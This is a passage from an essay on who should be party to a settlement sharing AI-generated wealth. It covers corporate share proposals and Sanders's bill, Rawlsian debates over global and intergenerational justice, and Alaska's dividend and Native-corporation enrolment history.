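| Gerstner's donated shares | Each donor | "All citizens" in principle; children with Trump Accounts so far | Most adults, and children abroad | Individual gifts and pledges, with no common scheme |
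| OpenAI's fund and 5% stakes | Each company, and perhaps Congress | American citizens | Everyone abroad, and residents without citizenship | No agreement among the companies |
| Trump's public stake | Unclear, though he spoke of meeting the companies | "The American public" | Everyone abroad | No detailed plan |
| Amodei's taxes | Congress and the president | People who lose income to AI | Mostly people abroad, though he wants allies to share some benefits | Ideas in an essay |

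Companies are only payers under Sanders's bill and Amodei's taxes. They would be parties to the 5 percent plan, since each could refuse. A donor is a party to a gift in much the same limited way that a company is a party to a windfall clause it signs.

Most of the world is left out, and Sanders's own reasoning makes that hard to justify. He wrote into the bill that AI derives its value from "humanity's collective intelligence" and that the wealth "must benefit humanity", but the payments would go only to people in the United States. A novelist in Brazil whose books helped to train a model would get nothing. Norway's oil fund owns shares in thousands of companies worldwide, and some of its holdings would probably shrink. Norwegians would then help to pay for a dividend to Americans without having been asked.

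Amodei wants a coalition of democracies to share AI's economic benefits among its members and help bring them to developing countries. But the coalition would also deny chips to its adversaries and try to make staying outside as unattractive as possible. A country that could not meet the coalition's standards might lose access to both the technology and its economic benefits.

### What a company's consent is worth

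A company can sign a contract as a single party, but the people who own it may want different things. Suppose a founder holds 20 million of a company's 100 million shares, and staff and outside investors hold the rest. If the company issues about 5.3 million new shares to a public fund, the fund owns 5 percent and everyone else's stake shrinks by a twentieth. If the founder donates 5 million personal shares instead, only the founder gives anything up. The founder might get the credit in both cases. In Axios's *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026), investors said OpenAI's offer looked like a publicity stunt.

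Staff and lenders have interests of their own. Under Sanders's bill, a company would have to issue a new share to the government for every share it later gave its staff, so paying people in shares would dilute the other owners twice as much. Lenders would lose no shares, but they might worry about directors who could put other goals ahead of profit. The bill also forbids using the new fund to bail out AI companies, so lenders could not count on it for a rescue.

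Some shareholders are also members of the public whom the proposals are meant to help. Several of the largest public pension plans stood to gain from Anthropic's share sale, according to Hornstein's *An Anthropic Windfall Could Await State Pension Funds*. A teacher in one of those plans might get a cheque from Sanders's fund but also end up with a weaker pension fund. When a company agrees to a settlement, usually only its executives, directors and perhaps its largest shareholders have agreed.

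The companies' bargaining power also depends heavily on law. Courts enforce their contracts and protect their ownership of the models, and Congress can change the rules that courts apply. DeHaven objects that the Norwegian and Alaskan funds hold money from resources those governments already owned or controlled, whereas AI companies are private. That is a good reason to ask for the companies' consent, but it takes the existing property rules as given. Sanders argues that AI is not purely private property, which bears on humanity's claim as a whole.

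Threatening to leave may not help a company much. Sanders's bill would still treat a company as American after a foreign one acquired it if its old shareholders kept more than half of the combined business, or if its managers and a substantial part of its operations stayed in the United States. The main exception is for companies with substantial business in their new home country, so a company would have to move real work abroad, not just register a new head office there.

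The Constitution probably protects the owners better. The government must pay compensation when it takes private property for public use, and courts might not accept that a demand for half of a company is merely a tax. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) treats this as an open question and also lists practical problems, including the huge number of businesses that might count as AI companies.

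The government can also pressure a company in ways that don't involve its shares. News of OpenAI's 5 percent offer came days after Washington had delayed the release of the company's GPT-5.6 model. Axios noted that the White House was then still deciding when OpenAI could widely release its most powerful models. There is no proof that OpenAI offered shares to get approval, and Semafor reports that Altman had first offered them the year before. But a company that needs the government's permission is in a weak position to refuse its terms. The company's consent would be poor evidence that those terms were fair, just as a small country's signature is when it faces sanctions.

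Companies can push back through politics. Sanders complained that negotiating with them is hard because they can spend huge sums to defeat candidates who favour regulation. Fortune (2026) reported that Altman had already met Sanders, at Altman's request, and said he accepted the principle of public shareholding but not a 50 percent stake. Companies may therefore help to shape even a compulsory scheme, but unlike parties to a contract, they cannot veto it if they lose the vote.

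The economic argument against compulsion is that it deters investment. The American Action Forum, a think tank critical of the bill, argues that placing the government in boardrooms would slow innovation. The bill also requires a company that later sells new shares to give the government an equal number, and this rule could do more damage than the initial tax. For example, if a company worth $100 billion and already half owned by the government sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre, it must give the government another $10 billion of shares. If the data centre is worth what it cost, the company is then worth $110 billion, but $20 billion of that belongs to the new shares, which leaves $90 billion for the existing ones. Private owners held half of those, so their stake falls from $50 billion to $45 billion. They break even only if the data centre is worth $20 billion, twice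 its cost.

This effect applies only to money raised by issuing shares. If the company paid for the data centre out of profits or with a loan, the government's existing stake would mean that it bore half the cost and received half the return. The initial tax also cannot deter investments already made. It could still deter new investors if they expected Congress to repeat it, and it would apply to young companies as soon as they grew large enough. Some slowing is part of the purpose for Sanders, who wants the public to be able to slow AI down. A windfall clause would discourage ordinary investment much less, because a company would owe nothing until its profits were enormous.

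A company that gives shares voluntarily may expect something in return. Nat Purser of the advocacy group Public Knowledge warned in The Next Web that a government holding AI shares might hesitate to enforce safety rules that would reduce their value. Zuckerman suspects that protection from regulation and competition is part of what the companies want from a public fund. In that case, the government and the companies would be the parties, and anyone harmed by an unsafe system would bear consequences of a deal they had no part in.

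But a compulsory stake creates the same conflict of interest, and a larger one if the government owns half. Bruce Schneier, a security expert, called Sanders's bill "absolutely nutty" for this reason in an interview with The Center Square. He would tax AI companies directly and have the government build a public AI system as an alternative to theirs. Companies would then be ordinary taxpayers, with no shares to offer in exchange for lighter rules. The government would still have some interest in the companies' profits, because its revenue would depend on them, but it would not vote on how the companies are run.

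## The case for individual people

Countries and companies can gain or lose money, but, leaving animals aside, only people can be well or badly off. A settlement can be good for Kenya only by being good for Kenyans, and it might help some of them and be terrible for others. On this view, an agreement among states or firms is justified only if its makers could justify it to each person who has to live under it.

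Suppose a country of 10 million people signs a settlement that raises its national income from $100 billion to $130 billion. Landowners and shareholders gain $50 billion, while two million clerks and call-centre workers lose $10,000 each. The government sees a large total gain, but even if the settlement is a Pareto improvement among states, it isn't one among people. The winners could cover the workers' combined loss of $20 billion and still be $30 billion ahead, but an agreement between governments need not require them to.

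In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argued that an act is justifiable to each person if nobody could reasonably reject the principles behind it. He compared people's objections one at a time, so small benefits to many people don't add up to outweigh a severe loss to one. The clerks could reasonably reject the terms above, because under another version nobody loses and the winners still gain. But the test doesn't give everyone a veto. A shareholder might object to paying compensation, but that objection is weaker because the shareholder ends up better off either way.

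One objection is that people also value things they can only have together, such as a language or a self-governing country. Individualists usually reply that these things matter because of what they do for the people who share them. On this view, a settlement could protect a nation's self-government, but someone would still have to justify that protection to any member who lost a lot because of it.

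Individuals already have claims of their own under human rights law. Gabriel and Kasirzadeh cite Article 27 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which says that everyone has the right to share in scientific advancement and its benefits. They argue that a sufficiently urgent need can override an owner's exclusive control of a technology, as with a drug during an epidemic. But they accept that it is unclear who has to meet such claims, since the drafters had mainly states in mind. They also accept that the argument seems to stop applying once people can meet their basic needs. It would therefore support paying a farmer who lives on $3 a day, but probably not paying an equal dividend to a Norwegian pensioner.

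### Beitz and Pogge against a settlement among peoples

Two philosophers used Rawls's own reasoning to argue that international agreements should be justifiable to individuals. Charles Beitz did so in *Political Theory and International Relations* (1979), which replied to Rawls's early sketch of the choice among peoples in *A Theory of Justice*.

Rawls hid people's talents and social class behind the veil of ignorance because nobody deserves to be born with them. Beitz's first argument extends this reasoning to natural resources, since nobody deserves to be born above an oil field either. He concluded that even representatives of separate, self-sufficient societies would insist on some redistribution of resources, in case their own society turned out to have too few to support just institutions and meet its members' basic needs.

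Beitz's second argument goes further. Rawls's principles apply within a society because its members take part in a common scheme that produces benefits and burdens. Beitz pointed out that trade, investment and international rules now form such a scheme across borders. If so, the people choosing principles for it should be individuals who don't know their nationality. Beitz thought they would choose Rawls's difference principle for the whole world, which allows economic inequalities only if they most benefit the worst off. Someone who didn't know their nationality would have about one chance in 24 of being American, and would be unlikely to accept a scheme that paid AI dividends only to Americans.

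The second argument fits AI better than the first. People worked and took risks to make AI models, whereas natural resources happen to lie under one country or another. But those people relied on the kind of cross-border scheme that Beitz describes.

Thomas Pogge argued in *Realizing Rawls* (1989) that nationality is like race, sex or social class. People don't choose it, they can rarely escape it, and it shapes their prospects from birth. Anyone who objects to privilege inherited through class should therefore also object to privilege inherited through nationality. In his later essay on the incoherence of Rawls's theories, Pogge added that Rawls judges a country's institutions by how its individual members fare, but judges international rules by the interests of peoples. Governments could then agree on trade rules that kept millions needlessly poor, and the rules might still pass Rawls's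 international test if each people kept decent institutions.

Rawls answered part of this in *The Law of Peoples*. He thought a country's wealth depends mostly on its political culture and institutions, and he noted that resource-poor Japan had done well while resource-rich Argentina had struggled. He also imagined two equally wealthy countries, one of which chooses to industrialize and save while the other prefers a more leisurely, pastoral life. Decades later the first is twice as rich. Rawls thought it would be wrong to tax the first country to pay the second, because the second had chosen freely.

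Pogge's side has a good answer to the second example, which is that a child born in the pastoral country had no say in its choices. Within one society, Rawls would not let children bear the full consequences of their grandparents' decisions. Pogge also denied that countries are mainly responsible for their own fortunes. Under current international rules, for example, whoever seizes power in a country can sell its oil and borrow in its name, which rewards coups.

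Rawls's reply seems weaker still when applied to AI. Portugal and Uruguay are decently governed but have no leading AI company, and neither could have afforded the hundreds of billions of dollars needed to build one. Their people didn't turn down an AI industry the way Rawls's pastoral country turned down factories.

Samuel Freeman, a student and defender of Rawls, offers a stronger reply. He argues that the difference principle is a guide for designing property law, taxation and the rest of an economic system, and that this design requires a political authority able to make and enforce the rules. The world has no such authority, only treaties and customs that depend on separate states. A worldwide AI settlement would supply some of what Freeman says is missing, since it would decide who owns the income and who must pay. He could answer that peoples remain free not to create one. The disagreement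 is then about whether the world's poorest people are already owed a justification for the present world economy, or would be owed one only after governments had agreed to share.

Even if Beitz and Pogge are right about what the terms should be, they haven't shown who has to sign. The people who choose the terms in their arguments are imaginary, and a government could negotiate terms that those people would accept. Pogge's main proposal, a levy on natural resources that would raise about 1 percent of world output, relied on governments to collect it.

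### Eight billion vetoes

Giving each person an actual veto would be unworkable. If each of eight billion people independently had a one-in-a-billion chance of refusing, the chance that all would accept would be about 0.03 percent. Listening to each person for one second, one at a time, would take more than 250 years.

A worldwide vote would be more practical, but it would bind the people who were outvoted, and it would need an electoral roll. Without a vote, individuals can be included through a representative with the power to bind them, as a lawyer in a class action can bind people who never went to court, or as recipients on a list that someone else has drawn up. Most proposals for AI dividends, including the Sanders bill, rely on a list, and the rules for that list decide who gets the money.

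### How Alaska drew up its list

Alaska has paid residents from its oil wealth since 1982. Prospectors had found huge reserves on state-owned land at Prudhoe Bay in 1967. The state's budget was $124 million in 1969, and by the 1981 fiscal year the state was collecting $3.7 billion from oil, or about $13,600 per adult. In 1976 voters approved a constitutional amendment that created the Permanent Fund, which receives at least a quarter of the state's mineral income. The legislature can spend the fund's earnings but not its principal.

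In 1980 the legislature decided to pay part of those earnings to adult residents, at a rate that rose with how long they had lived there:

dividend = $50 × years of residence since 1959, when Alaska became a state

Under Alaska's plan, a one-year resident would have received $50 and someone who had lived there since 1959 would have received $1,050. The Zobels, a couple who had moved to Alaska in 1978, sued. They won in the trial court but lost in Alaska's Supreme Court by three votes to two. The U.S. Supreme Court then struck the plan down by eight votes to one in *Zobel v. Williams* (1982).

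Chief Justice Burger, writing for seven of the eight, asked only whether the distinctions rationally served a legitimate purpose, which was the easiest test for the state to pass. Alaska offered three purposes. The first was to encourage people to stay, but a payment for the years 1959 to 1980 could not influence where anyone had lived in those years. The second was to protect the fund from residents who, expecting to share equally with a growing population, would demand quick, risky returns. Burger replied that rewarding past residence would not help with this, even if rewarding future residence would.

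Alaska's remaining aim was to reward people for what they had contributed to the state, which the Court held was not a legitimate purpose. If Alaska could base dividends on length of residence, Burger asked, what would stop a state from doing the same with university fees, government jobs or taxes? States could then divide their citizens into "expanding numbers of permanent classes." Under the plan, even someone born in Alaska in 1962 would have received $100 less than someone who moved there in 1960.

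Justice O'Connor agreed with the result but thought a state could reasonably reward contributions, for example by paying people for years of volunteer work. She objected that Alaska's plan put people who moved from other states at a disadvantage, and that length of residence was a poor measure of contribution, since a recent arrival might have done far more for Alaska than someone who grew up there. Justice Rehnquist, the lone dissenter, thought the state was entitled to recognize the hardships of its early residents, and doubted that the plan would keep newcomers away, since it paid them too.

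The same dispute could arise over AI. A settlement might pay more to people whose writing helped to train the models, or to citizens of countries that funded early research. O'Connor's point would apply to the first group if contributors were paid by the word, because someone who posted thousands of idle comments would receive more than the author of one important scientific paper.

Alaska's legislators had prepared for defeat by passing an equal dividend as a backstop 11 days before the ruling, according to *What were the original arguments for Permanent Fund Dividends?* by Cliff Groh, who worked on the bill as a legislative assistant. Governor Jay Hammond was so discouraged by the Court's decision that he almost didn't sign the bill, Cole writes in *Dunleavy history lesson goes wrong on 'Dividend Appreciation Day'*, but he signed it two days after the ruling. The Alaska Legislature's *An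 Act Providing for permanent fund dividends* (1982) divided the available money equally among eligible people. It required six months' residence and included children, whose parents or guardians could claim for them. The act also contained sections that would have rewarded years of residence from January 1982 onward, but they never took effect.

The 1980 plan would have paid a total of $1,600 to three adults with 21, ten and one years of residence. To show the effect of the change, the table divides the same amount under other rules, assuming that the newest resident has one child.

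| Recipient | 1980 plan | Equal shares for adults | Equal shares for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, 21 years | $1,050 | $533 | $400 |
| Adult, 10 years | $500 | $533 | $400 |
| Adult, 1 year | $50 | $533 | $400 |
| Child of the newest resident | $0 | $0 | $400 |

The newcomer's household goes from $50 to $533 and then to $800, although the fund pays out the same amount each time.

Alaska's first equal dividend was $1,000, and 470,897 people received it, according to figures from the Alaska Permanent Fund Dividend Division. The payment fell from about $1,700 in 2024 to $1,000 in 2025, the smallest ever after inflation, according to KMXT's *The 2025 Alaska Permanent Fund dividend will be $1,000* (2025). The governor had proposed roughly $3,900, but lawmakers budgeted $1,000. In 2026 nearly 600,000 people qualified for $1,000 plus $200 towards energy costs, according to *Alaska to Pay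 Nearly 600,000 Residents $1,000 PFD Plus $200 Energy Relief* (2026).

Alaskans are beneficiaries of this arrangement more than parties to it. They voted for the fund in 1976, but no contract guarantees them a dividend of any size. Adult citizens can at least vote out legislators who cut the dividend, an option that children and immigrants without citizenship do not have.

### Who goes on the list

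The equal formula didn't settle who was eligible. The division's *Historical Timeline* records that the legislature raised the residence requirement to two years in 1989, and that a court cut it to one year in 1990. Lawmakers excluded felons in 1989 and some people with repeated lesser convictions in 1996. In 2001 Alaska's Supreme Court ruled that immigrants who intended to stay could qualify.

The division publishes its current rules in its *Frequently Asked Questions* and on its *Immigration* page. A worldwide list would need a rule for each of the same groups.

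| Group | Alaska's rule | Difficulty for a worldwide list |
|---|---|---|
| People living away from home | Generally ineligible after more than 180 days away in a year, unless the law allows the reason | Two countries might both list them, or neither |
| Migrants | Permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum can qualify | Migrants without papers may fear registering |
| Children | Need an eligible adult sponsor | A parent may spend the money, or never apply |
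| Prisoners | Ineligible for a year in which they were in prison for a felony | Some governments imprison their opponents |
| Stateless people | Must fit one of the immigration categories | They may have no document that any country accepts |

Alaska has had to fix gaps in how its dividend reaches individuals. Children whose parents never applied can claim the missed payments between their 18th and 20th birthdays, but the 1982 act barred children from suing the state if their parents applied and spent the money. Since 2018, tribal courts have had their own form for claiming on behalf of children in their custody. In September 2026, according to *2026 PFD Amount* (2026), the division introduced a way for people to seek past dividends after a court had overturned their convictions.

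Alaska can manage all this because it has birth certificates, border records, courts and only about 740,000 inhabitants. The World Bank has estimated that about 850 million people have no official proof of identity. A worldwide scheme that required it would leave out about a tenth of humanity, probably including many of the people who need the money most.

*Zobel* doesn't settle how far the list should extend. The Court told Alaska to treat its residents alike, but Texans still receive nothing from Prudhoe Bay, and no justice suggested they should. Beitz and Pogge object to drawing that kind of boundary between countries, and a lot of money depends on where it is drawn. Nayebi's *When Do AI Gains Become Broadly Shareable?* (2025) models when AI could fund a transfer worth 11 percent of American GDP. If the government captured about 15 percent of AI income, AI would have to make automated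 tasks around 5.6 times as productive as before, or 3.2 times if the government captured a third. The paper leaves open who should receive the money. Eleven percent of GDP is now roughly $3.4 trillion a year, or about $10,000 for each American or $425 for each person on earth.

### Paying everyone on earth

The Windfall Trust, a nonprofit, is working on a fund that would pay people in every country. The trust began at the Future of Life Institute, an American organization concerned with risks from powerful technologies, which was turning it into a separate body in late 2024. The institute's *The Windfall Trust* describes a fund that belongs to all of humanity and entitles "everyone born on earth" to a share. AI companies might supply the money through a windfall clause. Payments would start with the most economically vulnerable people and eventually provide an income floor for everyone.

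Anna Yelizarova, a founding researcher of the trust, makes a fuller case in *The Missing Institution* for giving individuals durable legal claims. She contrasts Alaska's dividend, which the state can reduce, with the Eastern Band of Cherokee Indians' payments of $3,000 to $6,000 twice a year from casino revenue. Tribal law protects these payments, and the tribe holds children's shares in trust until they grow up. But the tribe starts with a membership roll based on ancestry, and no such roll exists for all of humanity.

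Yelizarova proposes "personhood-based entitlements", so citizenship, work and past contributions would not matter. In principle, that would settle several rows of the table, because a prisoner and a Rohingya refugee without a passport would both qualify. She doesn't explain how the trust would check that a claimant exists, has claimed only once and is still alive. Starting with the poorest would make this harder, because the trust would also have to know people's incomes.

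It would still make sense to start there. In O'Keefe and colleagues' example, a company owes $488 billion, which is $61 each for eight billion people. If the money went only to the tenth of humanity living on less than $3 a day, they would get about $610 each, which would transform many of their lives.

The trust might find people using methods that other schemes have tried. In 2020 and 2021 the government of Togo, working with the charity GiveDirectly, used satellite images and phone records to identify poor residents and paid them through their phones. Applicants needed a voter card and access to a phone, so people who lacked either one could miss the payments. World, a project that Sam Altman co-founded, scans people's irises to check that each user is a different human being. Users don't need a passport, but the project still needs a government's permission to operate. Kenya suspended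 it in 2023, and a Kenyan court later ordered it to delete the data it had collected there.

Recipients may also need protection from people offering to buy their future payments. Yelizarova recalls that Russia gave its citizens vouchers for shares in state companies after the Soviet Union fell, and that many people who needed cash sold them cheaply to brokers. Alaska bars residents from signing their dividends over to anyone except government agencies. A worldwide fund could do the same, though a poor family might reasonably prefer a lump sum now to small payments for decades.

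Funding is another difficulty. Equal Right's *Global Basic Income* describes a proposal by thinkers including the economist Yanis Varoufakis, under which companies going public would put a percentage of the shares into a common fund for everyone in the world. If Anthropic had contributed a tenth of the shares in its recent $93.5 billion sale, the fund would have gained a little over $1 per person, and people would have received only the dividends on that amount.

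The legal form also determines whether recipients could enforce their claims. In an early plan, *Windfall Trust*, Yelizarova listed several options, including a Swiss association, a Guernsey trust and an Islamic endowment, and expected a prototype to take about a year. English law, for example, requires trustees who owe each beneficiary a fixed share to be able to list every beneficiary. The rule is looser if the trustees can decide who gets what, but in 1986 an English court still struck down a discretionary trust for the 2.5 million inhabitants of West Yorkshire because the group was too large for the trust to work. A charitable trust for the world's poor would probably avoid both problems. But the attorney general would normally enforce it, so a woman in Malawi whose payment never arrived would have to persuade a British official to take up her case.

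## The case for future generations

A list of everyone on earth would quickly go out of date, because about 130 million people are born each year. At that rate, about 6.5 billion people would be born over the next fifty years, and the United Nations expects a world population of roughly 10 billion by then. Most of the people living under a fifty-year settlement in its last year would therefore have been born after it began.

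People have always inherited agreements they didn't make, but someone born without land or shares could usually earn a wage. If AI ends up doing most paid work, income will depend mainly on what people own, and a settlement that hands out ownership once could determine who is rich for a very long time. A stake of $10,000 that earns 5 percent a year above inflation, with everything reinvested, grows to about $1.3 million in a century, while a family left out of the settlement would have no stake to grow.

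The living might also give up little by including future people. In Drexler's example of thousandfold growth, they could set aside half of everything and still be 500 times as rich as before. On his logarithmic scale, they would lose only about a tenth of their gain (ln 2 out of ln 1,000).

People in 2100 may be much richer on average than people today, but that doesn't help someone born into a family with no shares and no way to earn a living. A sceptic could object that saving for future generations takes from the poor to give to the rich, but this may be true only on average.

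### Bargaining without the unborn

Unlike the negotiators in the standard bargaining model, the unborn can't refuse or consent, and they have nothing to offer in return for a share. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intergenerational Justice* describes this imbalance as permanent. A weak country may grow strong and take revenge, but someone born in 2150 can never hurt the signers of a 2030 settlement, except perhaps by ruining something the signers hoped would outlast them.

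Some philosophers conclude that future people have no rights against the living, because on the "will theory" holding a right means being able to enforce or waive it, which the unborn cannot do. On the rival "interest theory", a right protects a person's interests whether or not that person can exercise it. The interest theory seems more plausible here, since a baby can't enforce or waive anything either, yet Alaska pays babies a dividend. It also matters little that the unborn have no rights yet, because they will have them once they are alive, and an earlier decision can violate them then, just as an electrician's bad wiring can injure a tenant born years after the job.

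Overlapping generations have some leverage over one another. People who sign a settlement at 40 will need younger people to nurse them at 80 and to keep paying what the settlement promised them. But this leverage doesn't protect people born after the signers have died, and it would protect even the younger people less if machines did the nursing.

### The non-identity problem

The philosopher Derek Parfit raised a stranger difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Each person grew from a particular egg and sperm, so if the parents had conceived a few months later, they would have had a different child. Large policies change who meets whom and when people have children. The European Commission has estimated that Erasmus, which sends students to universities abroad, may have led to more than a million births since 1987. A worldwide income from AI would probably alter far more births. After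 several generations, perhaps nobody alive would have existed without that income.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Nonidentity Problem* describes a case of Parfit's that it calls Depletion. A community uses up its resources instead of conserving them, and people live slightly better for two centuries, then much worse. But these later people would never have existed if the community had conserved. If their lives are still worth living, it is hard to say the choice was worse for them.

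The same thing could happen with the gains from AI. Suppose the parties can pay everyone $12,000 a year for sixty years, which would exhaust the fund, or $8,000 a year indefinitely. They choose the first plan, and a woman born in 2100 gets nothing. She can't complain that she would otherwise have had $8,000 a year, because under the other plan her parents would probably never have met. Comparing her life with the situation before the settlement doesn't show a loss either, because she had no income then. Nor does comparing it with the disagreement point, since she wouldn't have existed if the talks had failed. The parties could truthfully say that they had made nobody worse off, however little they left behind.

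Some philosophers accept that she has no complaint of this kind. Others change the definition of harm. On the "threshold" view, people can harm her by causing her to live below a standard that everyone is owed, even if she would not have existed otherwise. Under a standard of meeting basic needs, the first plan harms her if it leaves her hungry. The parties would then need to measure her position against that standard, since she has no earlier or alternative condition to use instead.

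But a threshold can miss real losses. The encyclopedia's entry on intergenerational justice gives the example of a thief who takes a new convertible from a rich man's garage. The owner is still far above any reasonable minimum, but the thief has clearly harmed him. A threshold of basic needs would let the parties leave future people with food, housing and medicine and keep everything else for their own heirs. Some philosophers therefore combine the two tests, so that an act harms someone if it makes them worse off or leaves them below the minimum. The combined test counts the theft as a harm, but the woman born in 2100 can still appeal only to the minimum.

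Parfit himself thought it makes no moral difference whether a choice changes who is born. He imagined two medical programmes, only one of which could be funded. One treats a condition during pregnancy and so helps particular children. The other has women postpone conception for two months, so that different, healthy children are born instead. He thought that if both prevent the same number of disabilities, they are equally worth funding. On this view the parties should compare how well people would live under each plan, whoever those people turn out to be. This becomes difficult when the plans lead to populations of very different sizes, because some ways of adding up well-being then favour a vast number of people whose lives are barely worth living. The difficulty doesn't arise between two payment plans that lead to about the same number of births.

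### Rawls's just savings principle

If future people have a claim, the living need to know how much to leave them. Simply adding up everyone's well-being can give an extreme answer, because there may be so many future people. In *The good news about just saving*, the philosopher Andreas Mogensen cites a model by the economist Kenneth Arrow in which the present generation should save at least two-thirds of what it produces.

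Rawls hoped to avoid such demands. His "just savings principle" requires a generation to save only until its successors can support just institutions, such as working courts and fair elections. After that, each generation must preserve those institutions but doesn't have to make the next one richer. A rich democracy could therefore spend its whole AI windfall on people now alive, as long as its institutions survived. Those institutions might fail if a few families came to own nearly everything and could buy elections, so the principle may still limit how a settlement divides ownership.

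The main criticism is that the people who choose principles behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have no reason to save. They know that they all belong to the same generation, though not which one, and each wants as much as possible. Nothing they do can change whether earlier generations saved, so they do best by spending whatever they have inherited.

In 1971 Rawls avoided this problem by supposing that the choosers care about their descendants. Critics found this assumption arbitrary, because elsewhere in the theory the choosers take no interest in one another. The assumption is also a weak basis for an AI settlement, since people who care only about their own descendants might save nothing for anyone else's.

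Rawls later adopted the philosopher Jane English's suggestion that the choosers must pick a savings rule they would want all earlier generations to have followed. Mogensen doubts that this is enough. The rule they would most like their ancestors to have followed may require a punishingly high rate of saving. And since the ancestors' saving affected who was born, the choosers might want them to have done exactly what they did, however unfair it was.

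Rawls thought it would "stretch fantasy too far" to imagine all generations choosing together, though this might seem simpler. *Justice and Future Generations* objects that a meeting of everyone now living is already a fantasy. Mogensen gives a better reason not to imagine a meeting of all generations, which is that the rule chosen there would determine who existed to attend.

Mogensen's own solution, which comes from decision theory, is that the choosers pick the option they would most like to learn they will pick. The choosers in every generation reason in the same way, so one group's decision to save is strong evidence that earlier groups decided to save too. Deciding to save is therefore good news about what they have inherited, although it can't cause their ancestors to have saved. Many decision theorists reject this kind of reasoning, and Mogensen doesn't claim that it yields a particular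 savings rate. Rawls's principle is probably more useful as a minimum for any settlement than as a formula for dividing AI wealth.

### The Alaska Native settlement

The Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act is an example of a settlement that gave shares only to people alive on the day it became law, December 18, 1971. After the Prudhoe Bay oil discovery, Congress needed to settle Native land claims before a pipeline could cross Alaska. The act extinguished those claims and in return gave new Native-owned corporations $962.5 million and title to 44 million acres, according to *Issuing New Stock in ANCSA Corporations* (Blair, 2016). Twelve regional corporations and more than 200 village corporations shared the land and money. A thirteenth regional corporation, for Natives living outside Alaska, got money but no land.

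To enrol, people generally had to be American citizens with at least one-quarter Alaska Native ancestry and be alive on the day the act became law. Village residents received 100 shares in their regional corporation and 100 in a village corporation, while those living elsewhere usually received only the regional shares. Roughly 74,000 people had enrolled by 1973, according to White's *A Tradition of Belonging*. The settlement came to about $13,000 and 600 acres per person, but the corporations held the money and land, and shareholders could not sell their stock.

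Some people alive at the time also missed out. In 1970 about half of Alaska's villages lacked satisfactory telephone or radio links, many residents spoke little English, and some young men were away in the armed forces during the Vietnam War.

Blair explains that the act had a cutoff because it was a legal settlement, and Congress treated the people then living as the parties to it. But the act extinguished the claims permanently, so a child born a week after the cutoff lost any claim to the land and received no shares in exchange.

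Alaskans came to call these people "afterborns". Cathy Brown, in the Juneau Empire, described a 28-year-old man who had received $6,000 in dividends in one year while his 25-year-old sister received nothing and could not vote for the corporations' boards. Afterborns could inherit shares or receive them as gifts, but a family's 100 shares had to be split among more people with each generation. Alaska Public Media's *ANCSA made only Natives born before December 1971 corporate shareholders* (2021) describes Justin Mitchak Gatten, a father of four in Utqiagvik who had inherited ten shares from his mother. His village corporation offered house plots to its original shareholders, but his shares didn't qualify him for one. He was renting an old military-style hut that depended on water deliveries.

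In February 1988, U.S. Congress' *Alaska Native Claims Settlement Act Amendments of 1987* (1988) let corporations issue new shares to Natives born after the cutoff if existing shareholders approved. Shareholders could give each new shareholder up to 100 shares and make them expire at the holder's death. Another amendment in 1992 let them include descendants with less than one-quarter Native ancestry.

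The people who had to approve the change were therefore the ones whose dividends and votes it would dilute. By 2016, six of the twelve regional corporations had agreed to admit people born after 1971. At least two more joined them on October 4, 2025, when shareholders of Bristol Bay and Bering Straits voted in favour, according to KDLG's *Bristol Bay Native Corporation opens enrollment to descendants* (2025) and Bering Straits Native Corporation's *2025 Annual Meeting Election Results* (2025). By then, the oldest people born after 1971 were 53. Village corporations have been slower, partly because the process requires lawyers, actuaries and repeated meetings.

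The corporations chose quite different terms.

| Corporation | Decision | Shares for each eligible descendant |
|---|---|---|
| Doyon (regional) | Admitted descendants in the early 1990s | 30 at birth and 70 more at age 18 |
| Sealaska (regional) | Admitted descendants in 2007; dropped the one-quarter ancestry rule in 2022 | 100 from age 18, expiring at death |
| Kuukpik (village) | Admitted descendants after six years of debate | 50, then five a year for ten years |
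| Bristol Bay (regional) | About 86% in favour in 2025 | 20, expiring at death |
| Bering Straits (regional) | Approved in 2025 | 50 |
| Ukpeaġvik Iñupiat (village) | Shareholders recommended new shares in 2017 | None by late 2021 |

Bristol Bay's figures show why its shareholders settled on 20 shares for each descendant. The corporation began with about 5,500 shareholders, who would have held around 550,000 shares, and it expects up to 12,000 descendants to enrol. If they all do, they will receive 240,000 shares. If the total payout stayed the same and every share earned an equal dividend, an existing holder's dividend would fall by about 30 percent. It would fall by almost 70 percent if each descendant received 100 shares. The corporation hopes to prevent any fall by increasing its earnings.

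Opinion in Bristol Bay took decades to change. Bristol Bay Native Corporation (2024) reports that support for opening enrolment rose from 27 percent in 1984 to 47 percent in 1994 and 69 percent in 2014, although half of the 2014 respondents said their support depended on keeping their benefits. A 2024 poll found 72 percent in favour, but that poll also included descendants, who stood to gain. By then about 60 percent of shareholders had inherited their shares or received them as gifts, and many probably had siblings or children without any. Supporters also wanted to pass on Native culture and prepare younger people to run the corporation.

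Opponents also had serious reasons. When Sealaska dropped its ancestry rule in 2022, 40 percent of shareholders did not support the change. Vikki Mata, a former Sealaska vice president, told KTOO (2022) that the change would reduce existing shareholders' voting power and dividends while elders were struggling with food and fuel prices. Sealaska had tried to address a similar worry in 2007 by giving elders 100 extra non-voting shares.

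Gerad Godfrey, a shareholder in the Afognak village corporation, opposed new shares for descendants, although he was born in 1972 and had resented being left out as a boy. He argued that the original owners had earned their advantage by giving up early timber dividends so that the company could build a contracting business. By 2021, that business paid about $20,000 a year on 100 shares.

The Alaskan votes are only partly encouraging for an AI settlement. Existing owners let later generations in, but these were their own relatives, who shared their culture and homeland. Shareholders in a worldwide fund would be voting to reduce their own income for the benefit of strangers' children. It would be safer to provide for later generations at the start, before anyone relies on a larger dividend.

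### Guardians and reserved shares

One way to represent the unborn is to appoint someone to speak for them. Wales has had a Future Generations Commissioner since 2016, under a law that requires public bodies to consider the long-term effects of what they do. The commissioner can investigate those bodies and make recommendations, but can't veto their decisions. A body that doesn't follow a recommendation normally has to explain why. The first commissioner, Sophie Howe, opposed a £1.4 billion motorway near Newport, and in 2019 the Welsh government cancelled it. The first minister cited its cost as well as the environmental damage, so it is hard to tell how much Howe's opposition mattered. A commissioner like this could warn negotiators that an AI settlement neglected future people, but would have no money to pay those people.

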